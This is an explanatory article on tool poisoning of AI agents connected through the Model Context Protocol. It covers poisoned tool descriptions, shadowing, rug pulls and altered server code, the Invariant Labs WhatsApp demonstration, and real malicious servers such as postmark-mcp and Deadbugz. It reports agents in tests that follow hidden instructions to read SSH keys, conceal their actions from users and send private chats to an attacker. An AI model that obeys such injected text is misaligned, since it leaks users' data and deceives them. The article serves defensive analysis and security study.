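# Tool poisoning attacks on AI agents: altered tools, stolen messages and missing integrity checks

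## How an AI agent finds, approves and runs a tool

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call outside programs, read what they return and choose the next step. These programs, called tools, might search a database or send a message, and third parties often write them. Agents usually connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. About a year later, a single directory listed more than 18,000 programs that provide tools, according to Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*.

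Tool poisoning means making a tool that looks benign act against its user. An attacker who controls a tool has two main routes: the text that describes the tool to the model, and the code that runs when the agent calls it. Either route can lead to exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone not entitled to it. The data at risk and the defences that might work differ between the routes. The difference is easiest to see by following one ordinary request, in which a user types "send Anna a message" into an AI application.

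### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application the user has open, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is the program that offers tools. The host creates a separate component, called a client, to connect to each server. In an example from the official guide (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Visual Studio Code creates two clients when a user connects it to one server for the monitoring service Sentry and another for local files.

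People generally find servers through public directories. One of these, mcp.so, hosts more than 20,000 tools from a wide mix of contributors, according to *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Developers upload either the source code or just an interface to code that runs elsewhere.

A local server runs on the user's machine. The client launches it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client should restart the process if it exits unexpectedly and shut it down by closing its input, so the process normally keeps running between requests. Unless someone has restricted it, the server has the same privileges as the client, as the Model Context Protocol project warns in its security guidance. It can therefore usually open any file the user can.

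A remote server runs on somebody else's computer, and the client reaches it over the web. Its code cannot open files on the user's disk, but the user cannot read that code or tell when the operator changes it. A careful user could at least inspect a local server's package before installing it. Hu and colleagues note that static analysis, which looks for harmful patterns in source code, can't be used on a tool that the user can access only as a black box.

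### One request from start to finish

Before Anna's message can be sent, the host needs a list of the available tools. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of tool definitions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, sets out the fields, mainly a name, a description in ordinary prose and an input schema, which is a formal list of the parameters the tool accepts. A messaging tool might have the name `send_message`, a one-sentence description, and a schema with two text fields, for the recipient and the body. In older revisions, the client and server began with a handshake. Since July 2026, each request stands alone, so the client can ask for the list immediately. The server may return a different list later.

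The host merges the definitions from every connected server into one registry and places them in the model's context, the text the model works from. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) explains that the description field has no limit on length or content and that agent frameworks insert it word for word.

The model then matches the request to a tool definition and produces a structured call with the tool's name and the arguments, "Anna" and the text of the message. It chooses by description alone because the code stays on the application's side, and *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its defence on this point. A description's wording can influence the choice even when it contains no harmful instruction. *TRUSTDESC* gives the example of a documentation-search tool whose description is full of superlatives, so that a model may call it even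 when the user has asked for a competing tool by name.

Whether a person approves the call depends on the host. The specification advises that a human should always be able to refuse a call, and that clients should show the user the inputs before sending them, to prevent data exfiltration. This is a SHOULD, which in technical standards means strong advice, not an obligation. The key principles that Model Context Protocol (2025) published with the previous revision are firmer, and tell hosts to obtain explicit consent before running any tool. But the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), quotes the project's documentation as saying that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

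When a host does ask for approval, the user often has little information on which to judge the request. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), a disclosure by a security company, reports a test in which the confirmation dialog of the coding application Cursor did not show the tool's full input, even in its extended view. Huang and colleagues later examined seven clients and found a milder form of the problem in Claude Desktop and Cline, which display every parameter but make the user scroll sideways to read a long value. They also describe approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "Approve" without reading, which grows with the number of prompts. So the user in the example probably sees a request to run `send_message`, perhaps with the start of the text, and agrees.

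The client now sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the code behind that name, called the tool's implementation. It then sends back a reply, such as a line of text confirming delivery. The host adds the reply to the model's context, and the model tells the user that the message was sent.

That confirmation is only text sent by the server. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a hypothetical document scanner that uploads every file to an attacker and then replies that it found no personal information. Neither the model nor the user could tell from the reply that the files had been uploaded.

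### What a hostile server can reach

An attacker who controls the server can change the definition, the implementation or the reply.

| Part of the tool | What the model receives | What the user usually sees | Private data within reach of a hostile change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The full text, before it chooses a tool | A name or a short summary | Whatever the agent can read or send with any of its tools, if the model follows the text |
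| Implementation | Nothing | Nothing, unless the user inspects a local server's code | The call's arguments and any account linked to the server; for a local server, the user's files as well |
| Reply | The full text, after the call | Often only the model's account of it | The same as for the definition, from that moment on |

Changes to a tool's definition work by indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool description. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell who wrote which part. The software developer Simon Willison has pointed out that it is dangerous to combine private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. An agent with a few tools connected can easily have all three.

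A poisoned tool definition contains hidden instructions to the model. It needs no harmful code, because the model carries out the instructions with the agent's legitimate abilities. In Invariant Labs' first test, Cursor had access to a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's definition led the agent to read the user's private SSH key, which is used to log in to other machines, and a configuration file that typically holds credentials for other servers. The agent then passed both to the attacker's server in an extra parameter.

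The second test involved a trusted email server and a malicious one. The malicious server's definition described a change to the trusted server's email tool, and the agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. This attack is called shadowing, because a definition from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tool. It could redirect Anna's message even if the messaging server were not malicious, and researchers extracted WhatsApp messages by a related method. These attacks fail when the model ignores or refuses to follow the hidden text, and models differ widely in how often they do.

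An altered implementation needs only an ordinary call from the model. The tool can deliver Anna's message as promised and also send a copy elsewhere. Where it runs determines what else it can take. Hu and colleagues explain that tool code typically has no access to the user's prompt, or to earlier calls and replies, unless the model passes them in as arguments. This fits a design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, and that the full history stays with the host.

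The principle covers data sent between client and server, but not files on the disk. Agents often keep their memory, including summaries of past interactions, in ordinary local files, and they commonly store passwords and access keys in a file called `.env`. Hu and colleagues stress that tool code on the same machine inherits the agent's access to all these files. A local messaging tool could therefore read summaries of last week's conversations even if no client ever sent it those conversations.

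A remote implementation has no such files to open, but the user may have given it access to an account. A server that sends messages on someone's behalf needs some access to that person's messaging service, which may include old messages. The NSA describes a similar problem with the server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, where users grant blanket access and the tools may be able to read and write to both private and public repositories.

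A server's author can also combine the two routes. Because the author writes the input schema, they could add a "background" field to a messaging tool, and a helpful model might fill it with text from the conversation. The implementation would then receive text it could not otherwise read.

Either part can change after the user has approved the tool, which is known as a rug pull. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that works normally for weeks, until its provider alters the code so that it also searches the user's Documents folder for financial files and uploads them. The tool keeps its name and version number, so no new approval prompt appears. This attack works as described only if the code runs on the user's machine. A remote wallpaper server would have to get the model to fetch the files, using a poisoned definition or a poisoned reply.

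An attacker can do much the same things through a tool's reply as through its definition, but later in the sequence. By then the agent may have gathered private material during the task. A review at installation cannot cover the reply, because the server writes it during the call. Under the specification, clients should validate results before passing them to the model. Shaikh and Montaruli count descriptions, the notes inside the input schema and replies as three "injection surfaces". The first two belong to the definition, and the implementation is not on their list because it never enters the model's context.

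### Competing meanings of "tool poisoning"

Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning attack" in April 2025 for malicious instructions in tool descriptions that the model can read and the user cannot see. Huang and colleagues extend the term to parameters and prompts. Ye and colleagues broaden it further to include attacks that contain no instructions but exaggerate a tool's merits so that the model prefers it. They call these attacks "implicit" and those that contain instructions "explicit".

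Bhatt and colleagues instead use "tool poisoning" to mean impersonation, in which an attacker publishes a tool that copies the name, description and schema of a trusted one, and the user or the model picks the copy. Impersonation needs no hidden instructions. MCP does not prevent it, because tool names must be unique only within one server, and two servers may share a name.

Some writers use "tool poisoning" loosely to include harmful code in a tool. Hu and colleagues, who study such code in detail, call this a "malicious tool attack". They observe that the attacker needs a user to install the tool, an agent to select it and code that does the damage, so an attractive description can help get a harmful tool installed and selected.

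Tool poisoning, in the broad sense defined at the start, covers both hidden instructions and harmful code. The narrower terms "poisoned definition" and "altered implementation" are also needed because a defence can stop one and not the other. Impersonation is best treated separately, as a way of getting a bad tool chosen, whichever kind of harm the tool then does.

### Hashes, signatures, pinning and sandboxes

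A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file or a piece of text. Changing even one character of the input changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash. A program can therefore quickly check whether a text has changed by comparing its current hash with an earlier one.

The publisher computes a signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show that the bytes are harmless, because a malicious developer can also sign a malicious tool.

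Pinning means recording the exact version or hash that the user approved and refusing anything different. Invariant Labs recommended it against rug pulls. A pin preserves whatever the user approved, including anything malicious, and it protects only the bytes that were hashed. If only the tool's definition was hashed, its code can still change.

A sandbox limits the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. The MCP project's security guidance recommends one for local servers, with minimal access by default and a way for the user to grant more. A sandbox might prevent a messaging server from opening the user's SSH key or contacting any address except the messaging service. The server could still send the attacker a copy of Anna's message through that service, because it has to be able to send messages. The sandbox does little against a poisoned tool definition, because the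 agent reads and sends the data with tools that run outside the sandbox.

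## The WhatsApp demonstration of April 2025

In April 2025 Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, two researchers at Invariant Labs, used only a poisoned tool definition to get an AI agent to send a user's WhatsApp chats to a stranger's phone number. The WhatsApp server was legitimate, and the agent never had to call the attacker's tool. Their post, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), became one of the most cited examples of tool poisoning, and several people who retold it got the mechanism wrong.

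### The forerunner of 1 April

Six days earlier, the company had published its notification on tool poisoning. The two tests on Cursor, the file theft through an extra argument and the redirected email, already used most of the same method. In *mcp tool poisoning*, on his personal site, Beurer-Kellner (2025) stresses that the function behind the fake adding tool was harmless and that nobody injected or executed any code. The agent read the files with its own disk access while it explained the mathematics of addition to the user, following hidden instructions to use the explanation as cover.

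Beurer-Kellner ran that server on his own machine, so data that reached it was still on the user's computer, and the function in the notification only returned a sum. To get the data, a distant attacker would have to host the server remotely or add code that sends the data on. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) gives a simplified copy of the example in which the function posts the stolen file to an outside address before it returns the answer. Willison's copy thus adds harmful code to the original's poisoned definition.

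The email test had no such gap, because the trusted email tool itself sent the data out. Invariant Labs concluded at the time that an attacker who combined shadowing with a rug pull could hijack an agent while the user's log showed only trusted tools in use. The WhatsApp experiment used that combination.

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard repeated the file theft on seven clients with almost the same hidden text, as reported in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026). It still worked in Cursor, which gave the tool the files once the user approved and showed no warning. It failed in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue because the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to read the files. The researchers thought the other three clients could allow the theft if a user had given them file access. The outcome depended heavily on which model was running, so a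 demonstration on one client doesn't show how another will behave.

### A trivia tool that changed on its second launch

For the WhatsApp experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected one agent to two MCP servers. One was whatsapp-mcp, a legitimate open-source project. According to its documentation, available in Archestra's *WhatsApp MCP server*, the user links it to a personal account by scanning a QR code with the phone. The server keeps the message history in a database on the user's computer, and the model receives messages only when the agent calls one of the server's tools, which include `list_chats`, `list_messages` and `send_message`. WhatsApp's encryption protects messages as they travel between devices, so it did not stop the agent from reading them on a device the user had linked.

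The attacker controlled the other server, which offered a single tool called `get_fact_of_the_day`. At installation, the tool had a harmless one-sentence description of a tool that provided a random fact, so a user who read it would have found nothing wrong.

On its second launch, the server returned a different tool description under the same name. Invariant Labs noted that some clients show a description when the user first adds a tool but do not tell the user when the description changes, so the earlier approval carried over. For a local server, restarting the application may be enough to trigger the change.

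The trivia tool's new description presented the attacker's phone number as a relay through which every WhatsApp message had to pass, with the real recipient's name moved into the body of the message. It also required the agent to attach the result of any earlier `list_chats` call, supposedly to prove the user's identity. The description included a warning that messages would otherwise fail and a note that the user did not need to be told. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, it called the genuine `send_message` tool with the attacker's number and the user's chats, and WhatsApp delivered the message as usual.

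Invariant Labs wrote that this could take the user's entire chat history "when in context", but the published instructions cover only what an earlier `list_chats` call had returned. According to the server's documentation, that tool lists chats with metadata, and a different tool, `list_messages`, retrieves the messages. The attack as published therefore probably took a list of chats with the latest message in each, rather than the entire history. An attacker could presumably have asked the agent to fetch more first, but the published text doesn't include such a request.

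The delay also protects the attacker, because a reviewer who examines the server on the first day finds a harmless trivia tool. The attacker can change the tool's description for just a few hours, or only for selected users, which makes the attack hard to trace.

### Why the agent never had to call the attacker's tool

The host gives the model every connected server's tool definitions at once, so the hidden text could influence the agent as soon as the client had fetched the tool list. Confirmation prompts are tied to tool calls, so none appeared for the trivia tool, which was never called.

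The security company Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping". Its *Jumping the line* (2025), published two weeks after the WhatsApp post, argues that the technique defeats two protections MCP is supposed to provide. A tool should be able to do harm only when it is called, and servers connected to the same host should be isolated from one another. The trivia server exchanged no data with whatsapp-mcp, but the model read the attacker's text and acted on it with a whatsapp-mcp tool.

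Trail of Bits ran its own test with a different payload. It used a description of a supposed workstation tool to tell the AI that every shell command needed a certain prefix, which actually opened the user's home directory to anyone on the machine. The clients and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) reports a similar theft of banking data, in which a weather server could not query the banking server directly but could get the AI to do so. The method evidently did not depend on a quirk of Cursor or WhatsApp.

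### What the user saw before clicking

The user still had one chance to stop the theft, because both Cursor and Claude Desktop ask for confirmation before a tool call. Invariant Labs published the dialog that Cursor displayed for `send_message`. The dialog appeared when the user expected it, for a tool the user trusted, and it was misleading in two ways.

The recipient appeared only as a phone number. Few people know their contacts' numbers by heart, so the attacker's number would look much like a friend's. The message field seemed to contain only "Hi". A long run of spaces after it pushed the stolen chats out of view to the right, and Cursor hid the scrollbar, so there was no sign of more text.

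The dialog nonetheless contained all the evidence, and a user who checked the number or scrolled sideways would have caught the theft. This suggests that a better design would help. A client could wrap long text, or show the contact's name and flag a number that isn't in the address book. Willison urged developers to stop hiding scrollbars, but he also pointed out that an attacker could have the model encode the stolen messages. A user who saw the encoded text might not recognise it, but could still notice the wrong phone number.

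Trail of Bits is more pessimistic about human approval in general. Many coding applications let users turn off approval prompts for commands, and people tend to consult an AI about things they don't know well, which makes them poor judges of what it proposes. The second point is convincing for shell commands but much weaker for WhatsApp, where anyone can tell that a greeting shouldn't include a list of their chats, provided the dialog shows it.

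### A theft that needed only an incoming message

On 9 April Beurer-Kellner and Fischer extended the post with an attack that required no malicious server. The attacker only had to send a message to the target's WhatsApp number. When the agent later called `list_chats`, the reply included that message, which brought the attacker's instructions into the model's context.

The text from the trivia tool did not work here. The researchers had to begin the message with characters that imitated the end of a chat record, so that the rest looked like part of the reply's structure and not like something a contact had written. They compared this to early SQL injection, in which an attacker writes input that breaks out of a database query. With that change, the agent in Cursor sent the attacker the phone numbers of the user's recent contacts.

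Invariant Labs found it slightly harder to attack through a tool's reply than through its description, and offered two possible reasons. Developers may train models to give less authority to instructions in a reply, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. A reply also occupies a less prominent place in the model's context. Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not test them. They described the extra difficulty as separate from the need to adapt the text, and gave no figures for it.

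This attack is not tool poisoning, even in the broad sense, because nobody changed a tool and whatsapp-mcp worked as intended, returning the messages it had received. A client that pinned every tool definition would have stopped the trivia tool's switch but not this attack. Willison asked the same day whether such a message could be used against any WhatsApp server. The whatsapp-mcp documentation now warns that prompt injection could lead to the theft of private data.

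### What the experiment can and cannot establish

The experiment showed that an untrusted server can endanger a trusted one even if nobody calls the untrusted server's tools, which people could reasonably have doubted before April 2025. A single successful run is enough to show that such an attack is possible.

The demonstration does not show how often such an attack would work. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer reported neither the number of attempts nor the model that Cursor was using. They also set up conditions that a real attacker could not count on. The victim must install the attacker's server and also have whatsapp-mcp, since the hidden text referred to its tool by name. The agent must already have listed the user's chats in the same session, and the user must then approve the message. Measuring success rates requires controlled experiments with many trials. The postmark-mcp and Deadbugz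 cases are more direct evidence on whether criminals use such methods.

Invariant Labs also had products to sell. Its post advertises its security platform, Invariant Guardrails, and its scanner, MCP-Scan, and its notification of 1 April recommended its own products for controlling the flow of data between servers. The company therefore had reason to pick a vivid example and little reason to publish failed attempts. This matters less for the claim that the attack is possible, because the company published the full text of its tool descriptions and others obtained similar results with the same technique. But it is a good reason not to treat words like "easily" in the post as a measurement.

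### Errors in later accounts

Two later descriptions show how the story changed. One is in *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP attacks and defences by researchers at Peking University and the technology company Tencent. The other is in the NSA's guidance of May 2026.

| | Invariant Labs | Wang and colleagues | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious part | A separate server with a trivia tool | The "malicious whatsapp-mcp project" | A separate malicious server |
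| What changed | The tool's description, which its own server switched | The trivia tool, "modified to exfiltrate" chats | The server's "benign instruction", which became malicious |
| When | At the server's second launch | Not stated | After the server's "second usage" |
| What the user experienced | A misleading confirmation dialog | Harmless daily trivia | No "notice or approval" |
| Status | An experiment | A "real-world example" | A demonstration, in a list of real-world issues |

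A defender who relied on Wang and colleagues' account would look in the wrong place. Inspecting the code of whatsapp-mcp for the theft would reveal nothing, because that project was the victim's trusted server. Inspecting the trivia function wouldn't help either. It returned a fact about an early computer virus and had no part in sending anything, since the agent never had to call it. The word "modified" also wrongly suggests that somebody tampered with an innocent tool. The attacker had owned the tool from the start and had written both descriptions. The mistake is confined to the example, as a few sentences earlier the researchers correctly define tool poisoning as placing malicious instructions in a description.

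The NSA's account is much closer to what happened. It correctly describes the two servers and attributes the theft to the tool descriptions. "Second usage" is misleading, however, because it suggests that someone has to use the trivia tool before it changes. A defender who took the phrase literally might start checking only after the tool's first call. The attack doesn't require that call, so the useful time to compare descriptions is when the server starts. "Without user notice or approval" is true of the switched description, which the user had no chance to review, but not of the outgoing message, which Cursor asked the user to confirm.

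An article in *MCP Horror Stories* (2025), a series by the container software company Docker, calls the discovery a "WhatsApp MCP vulnerability", although it also labels whatsapp-mcp as legitimate. The name might lead readers to look for a patched version of the server, but no bug fix there would remove the attacker's text from the model's context. Docker also describes the loss as months of conversations, which is far more than the published instructions asked for.

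### Whether a sandbox would have helped

Invariant Labs wrote that sandboxing the MCP server was "not a relevant mitigation", since the attack relied only on the agent following instructions. This is essentially correct for the trivia server, which did not have to open any of the user's files or contact any outside address. It supplied text that the client had asked for, and even the strictest sandbox has to let a server list its tools.

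The server changed its description on its second launch, so it needed some record that it had run before. If it kept that record in a file, a sandbox that deleted the server's files after every session would make each launch look like the first, and the harmful description would never appear. An attacker could easily get around this, for example by changing the description on a fixed date.

Docker proposes isolating the other server, whatsapp-mcp, with its MCP Gateway, which runs servers in containers and controls their network traffic. The company says this would stop whatsapp-mcp from contacting an unauthorised phone number. But whatsapp-mcp sends all its messages to WhatsApp's own service, so the network address is the same whether a message is for the attacker or a friend, and a network filter cannot tell them apart. The outgoing proxy that the NSA recommends, which permits only listed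 web addresses, would have the same limitation.

To block the attacker's number, a program has to read the recipient in the `send_message` call and compare it with a list of people the user allows. A custom check on tool calls, which Docker's product also accepts, could do this, but the user would have to approve every new contact. The check would work just as well without a container. Docker, which sells the Gateway, describes these protections but does not report testing them against the attack.

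The claim by Invariant Labs is also limited to sandboxes around the server. In the file theft of 1 April, Cursor's agent read the SSH key using its own disk access. Running the agent in a sandbox without access to the key's folder would have prevented that, whatever the tool's description contained.

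## Malicious tool servers published by real attackers

Attackers have used both routes in real attacks. In September 2025, the publisher of an email server called postmark-mcp changed its implementation to copy users' outgoing messages to an outside address. In August 2026, someone tried to spread a server whose tool definitions became malicious after a few calls, in a campaign now known as Deadbugz. Security companies documented the code in both cases in enough detail for others to check, but they know far less about the victims.

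### The extra line in postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send email such as receipts and newsletters. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, maintains a genuine MCP server on GitHub that lets agents send emails (including from templates), list the templates and fetch delivery statistics. Postmark had never published this server on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, so the name postmark-mcp was available there. On 15 September 2025, an npm account called phanpak published a copy of the genuine code under that name.

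The copied server worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line to the function that sends an email. The line put an address in the blind-copy field, at a domain that hosted a shop for Paris-themed gifts. Postmark's service then delivered each message to both the intended recipient and that address, and the recipient could not see the extra copy.

The agent had no sign of the change either. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints the full code of version 1.0.18. The tool's input schema has no blind-copy field, and its reply lists only the message's ID, recipient and subject. In the WhatsApp experiment, Cursor's confirmation dialog contained the evidence, though it was out of view to the right. A postmark-mcp user who read a whole confirmation dialog would have seen the correct recipient and message, but no blind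 copy. In this code, the server also reports its version to clients as 1.0.0, whichever release the user has installed.

In the code that Snyk published, the added line that copied emails is only in the tool for ordinary emails, not in the tool for template emails. Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, wrote that the server copied every email, and most later accounts repeat this. The line also affected only mail that an agent sent through postmark-mcp, so it wouldn't copy a password reset that a shop's own software sent directly to Postmark. Koi's list of exposed material, which includes password resets, invoices and internal memos, is therefore a list of what an agent might have sent.

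Some press accounts confused the two routes. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* says the line "told agents" to add the blind copy. No such instruction reached a model, and a defender searching the tool descriptions would not have found one.

### Two days of clean versions

Koi published its report on 25 September and presented the case as a betrayal of long-standing trust. It stressed that the tool had worked flawlessly for fifteen versions and become part of developers' daily work, and it warned of tools that stay legitimate "for months" before they turn malicious. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* repeats Koi's line about an assistant that copies emails to an outside server for months.

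The dates rule this out for postmark-mcp. Snyk's timeline puts the first version on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September, and shows the package gone from npm by 25 September. The *postmark-mcp* entry in the package database of ReversingLabs, a separate security company, supports the early dates, as it listed version 1.0.9 as 14 days old on 29 September. All the clean versions therefore appeared within about two days, and the malicious ones were available for about eight.

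The number of releases could make the package look long established to anyone who didn't check their dates. The publisher's account was older and maintained 31 other packages, which may have reassured people who looked it up. But most users of postmark-mcp probably installed a malicious version from the start. This makes the case a weaker example of a rug pull than its reputation suggests and a stronger example of impersonation, since people had little reason to install the package except Postmark's name. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out that installing the genuine server from GitHub would have kept them safe.

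Koi wondered whether a legitimate developer had run into money trouble or received a tempting offer. The developer could have changed their mind within two days, but a plan from the beginning fits the dates better. Semgrep thinks the motive will probably never be known.

Koi found the theft because its software flagged a change of behaviour in version 1.0.16. Its researchers contacted the developer, who did not reply and deleted the package from npm. The next day, the public database of malicious packages listed it as malicious from version 1.0.16 (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). Deleting a package from npm does not uninstall it, so existing installations went on sending blind copies until users removed them. Postmark advised users to check their email logs, where the copies would have been visible.

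### Downloads and stolen emails

The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total. Koi calculated its much larger figures for stolen mail by multiplying the number of downloads in a week by two assumed values.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1,643 downloads in total | Counted |
| 1,500 downloads a week | Counted |
| 20% of those in active use | Koi's assumption |
| 300 organisations | 20% of 1,500 |
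| 10 to 50 emails a day from each | Koi's assumption |
| 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day | 300 multiplied by 10 and by 50 |

Koi called the result a "guestimate", but ITPro reported the daily total without that caveat. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* gave the starting number as 15,000 users, 20% of which would be 3,000, not 300.

Even the counted downloads are a poor guide to the number of victims. npm counts downloads rather than people, and its count includes automatic downloads by mirrors and security scanners, which tend to increase when many new versions are released in a short time. Some of the 1,643 downloads were of the clean versions. Postmark could in principle count the stolen emails, since every copy passed through its service, but its statement gives no number.

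### Deadbugz and the third call

On the evening of 10 August 2026, one GitHub account sent 23 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's files) to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects within 74 minutes. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, found that 17 of them added the address of a remote MCP server to a project's configuration. If a maintainer had accepted one of these, people who used the project with an MCP client could have been connected to a server they had not chosen.

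Four other requests configured the client to run a Python script in a hidden folder of the user's home directory. A pull request cannot put a file there, so these would have worked only on a machine that already had the script. The remaining two were submissions to directories or listings.

The server was called productivity-suite and had two working tools, one to format text and another to summarise it. It counted each client's tool calls, and after the third, it returned different text when the client requested the tool list. The new text contained instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, the user's command history and configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines. It also included an instruction to hide the search from the user. The server made the same switch in its prompts, which are ready-made instructions that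 an MCP server can offer alongside its tools.

The attack could work only if the client fetched the tool list again after the third call. The server advertised that its tool list could change, an MCP feature that lets compatible clients refresh it. A client that kept using its original list would not have passed the new definitions to the model. Even a model that received the new text might have refused to follow it.

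Fogel's team triggered the change with harmless requests and found that the hostile text matched source code the account had published openly. When the team reviewed the pull requests, 19 were closed and four were open, and nobody had merged any of them through GitHub's merge function. A maintainer could still have copied a change by hand, or a user could have connected to the server directly. But Fogel documents no stolen credential, so the evidence covers only the instructions the server sent to agents.

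The campaign's purpose is also uncertain. The code could notify its operator when a client connected and when it reached the third call, which suggests that someone wanted to follow the results. But the source was published under the same account that sent the pull requests, which is odd for a thief and would also fit a stunt or an experiment. The hidden text included a Bitcoin address, which Fogel treats as a marker of the campaign, not as evidence of any payment.

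### Why a short inspection finds nothing

The tool list in productivity-suite changes only on the third tool call, so a reviewer who connects and reads the list sees two harmless descriptions. A more careful reviewer who tries each tool once makes only two calls and doesn't trigger the change. Even after a third call, the reviewer has to request the list again to see the change. A scanner that reads the definitions once, at installation, sees only the harmless descriptions.

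The separate count for each client makes the problem worse. If a user complains that an agent is behaving strangely, an investigator who opens a new connection to the server starts at a count of zero and receives the clean text, while the user's client still receives the hostile version.

Invariant Labs' trivia tool turned malicious on its second launch, so a reviewer could expose it by restarting the application. Deadbugz turned malicious only through ordinary use, at a threshold of three calls. Longer testing would have exposed it too, but an attacker can easily raise the threshold to three hundred.

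Reading the Deadbugz source code would have been more effective, because the hostile text was there from the start. But most of the pull requests pointed to a remote server, where the code that runs may not match the published source. With postmark-mcp, comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 reveals the added line. Fogel recommends that clients pin each approved definition and ask the user again when it changes.

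Hostile MCP servers also arrive as part of larger malware. Endor Labs analysed a group of npm packages that stole credentials, spread copies of themselves and installed a rogue MCP server in coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. The malware then used prompt injection against the assistant. These attackers could already run code on the machine, so unlike Deadbugz, they did not depend on the model following their instructions.

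### Servers that attack as soon as they start

Five days after its postmark-mcp report, Koi described a second malicious server, an npm package called mcp-runcommand-server that let agents run system commands. Its publisher released a clean version on 6 September 2025 and a harmful update on 30 September. The update opened reverse shells, which connect the victim's computer to the attacker's and let the attacker run commands on it. One opened when npm installed the package and another when the server started, so even someone who installed it only to inspect it was exposed. With 24 days of clean use and hundreds of installs, it is a better example of a patient rug pull than postmark-mcp. According to Checkmarx's *NPM Malware Alert*, a Checkmarx researcher reported the package on 1 October, and npm removed it.

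Later that month, *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025) described three similar servers on the main registry for Python packages, with 1,600 downloads in total. They connected to the same attacker's address. Their documentation stated, in Chinese, that the server connects to a remote address when it starts. Korolevski suspects that the attacker disclosed this to make it look innocent.

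On 26 November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported a campaign against cryptocurrency traders. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) summarises the findings. The attackers published two servers on GitHub as tools for checking a user's points on the exchanges Lighter and Aster. As soon as an application such as Claude or Cursor launched one, the server downloaded a program that steals data and a clipboard hijacker, which swaps a copied wallet address for the attacker's. According to both that article and The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), the theft happens before the agent's first tool call, so asking the user to approve calls comes too late.

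In all these cases the harmful code runs at installation or start-up, before anyone calls a tool and without involving the model. The attackers could have hidden the same code in any software package. MCP helps them mainly because people install many small servers from strangers, and the host launches each local server with the user's own privileges.

Other impostors were malicious from their first version. Koi found a copy of the WaterCrawl MCP server with five versions, all malicious and all published on the same day. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) lists a package that posed as the official server for the Postgres database and, during installation, sent out details of the computer it was being installed on.

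### Genuine servers in attackers' hands

Following Semgrep's advice to use only servers that come directly from their developers would have protected users from the impostors, but it does not help when attackers take over the developer's own package. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three releases of the official MCP server from Postman, which makes tools for software developers, as malicious.

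On 9 September 2026, an attacker used the maintainer account of a genuine server called dforge-mcp for 105 minutes, according to an investigation by the security company CloudSEK reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. The attacker's first release would not install. The second was the latest version for almost 36 minutes and gave the attacker a remote shell on any machine that launched the server. It had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built, because the attacker had published it through the project's own release process. CloudSEK's researchers noted that provenance does not show whether the source is trustworthy.

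In the same month, attackers altered a plugin that adds long-term memory to the agent software OpenClaw. The plugin is not an MCP server, but the case shows how much an altered tool can access when its job involves handling the conversation. According to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*, which draws on research by the security company Socket, the malicious code ran whenever the plugin recalled memories for a new prompt. The code targeted passwords and access keys, and the altered plugin also exposed the user's prompts to the attacker.

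### How often it happens and what it costs

Almost all these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Koi's account of postmark-mcp ends with an advertisement for its own gateway. Snyk recommended MCP-Scan, an Invariant Labs scanner that Snyk now offers, while acknowledging that the attack used a backdoor in code, not prompts or poisoned context. This commercial interest is a reason to distrust the estimates and adjectives more than the code, which other people can check. Snyk printed the postmark-mcp file in full, and OSV's record credits Google's open-source security team.

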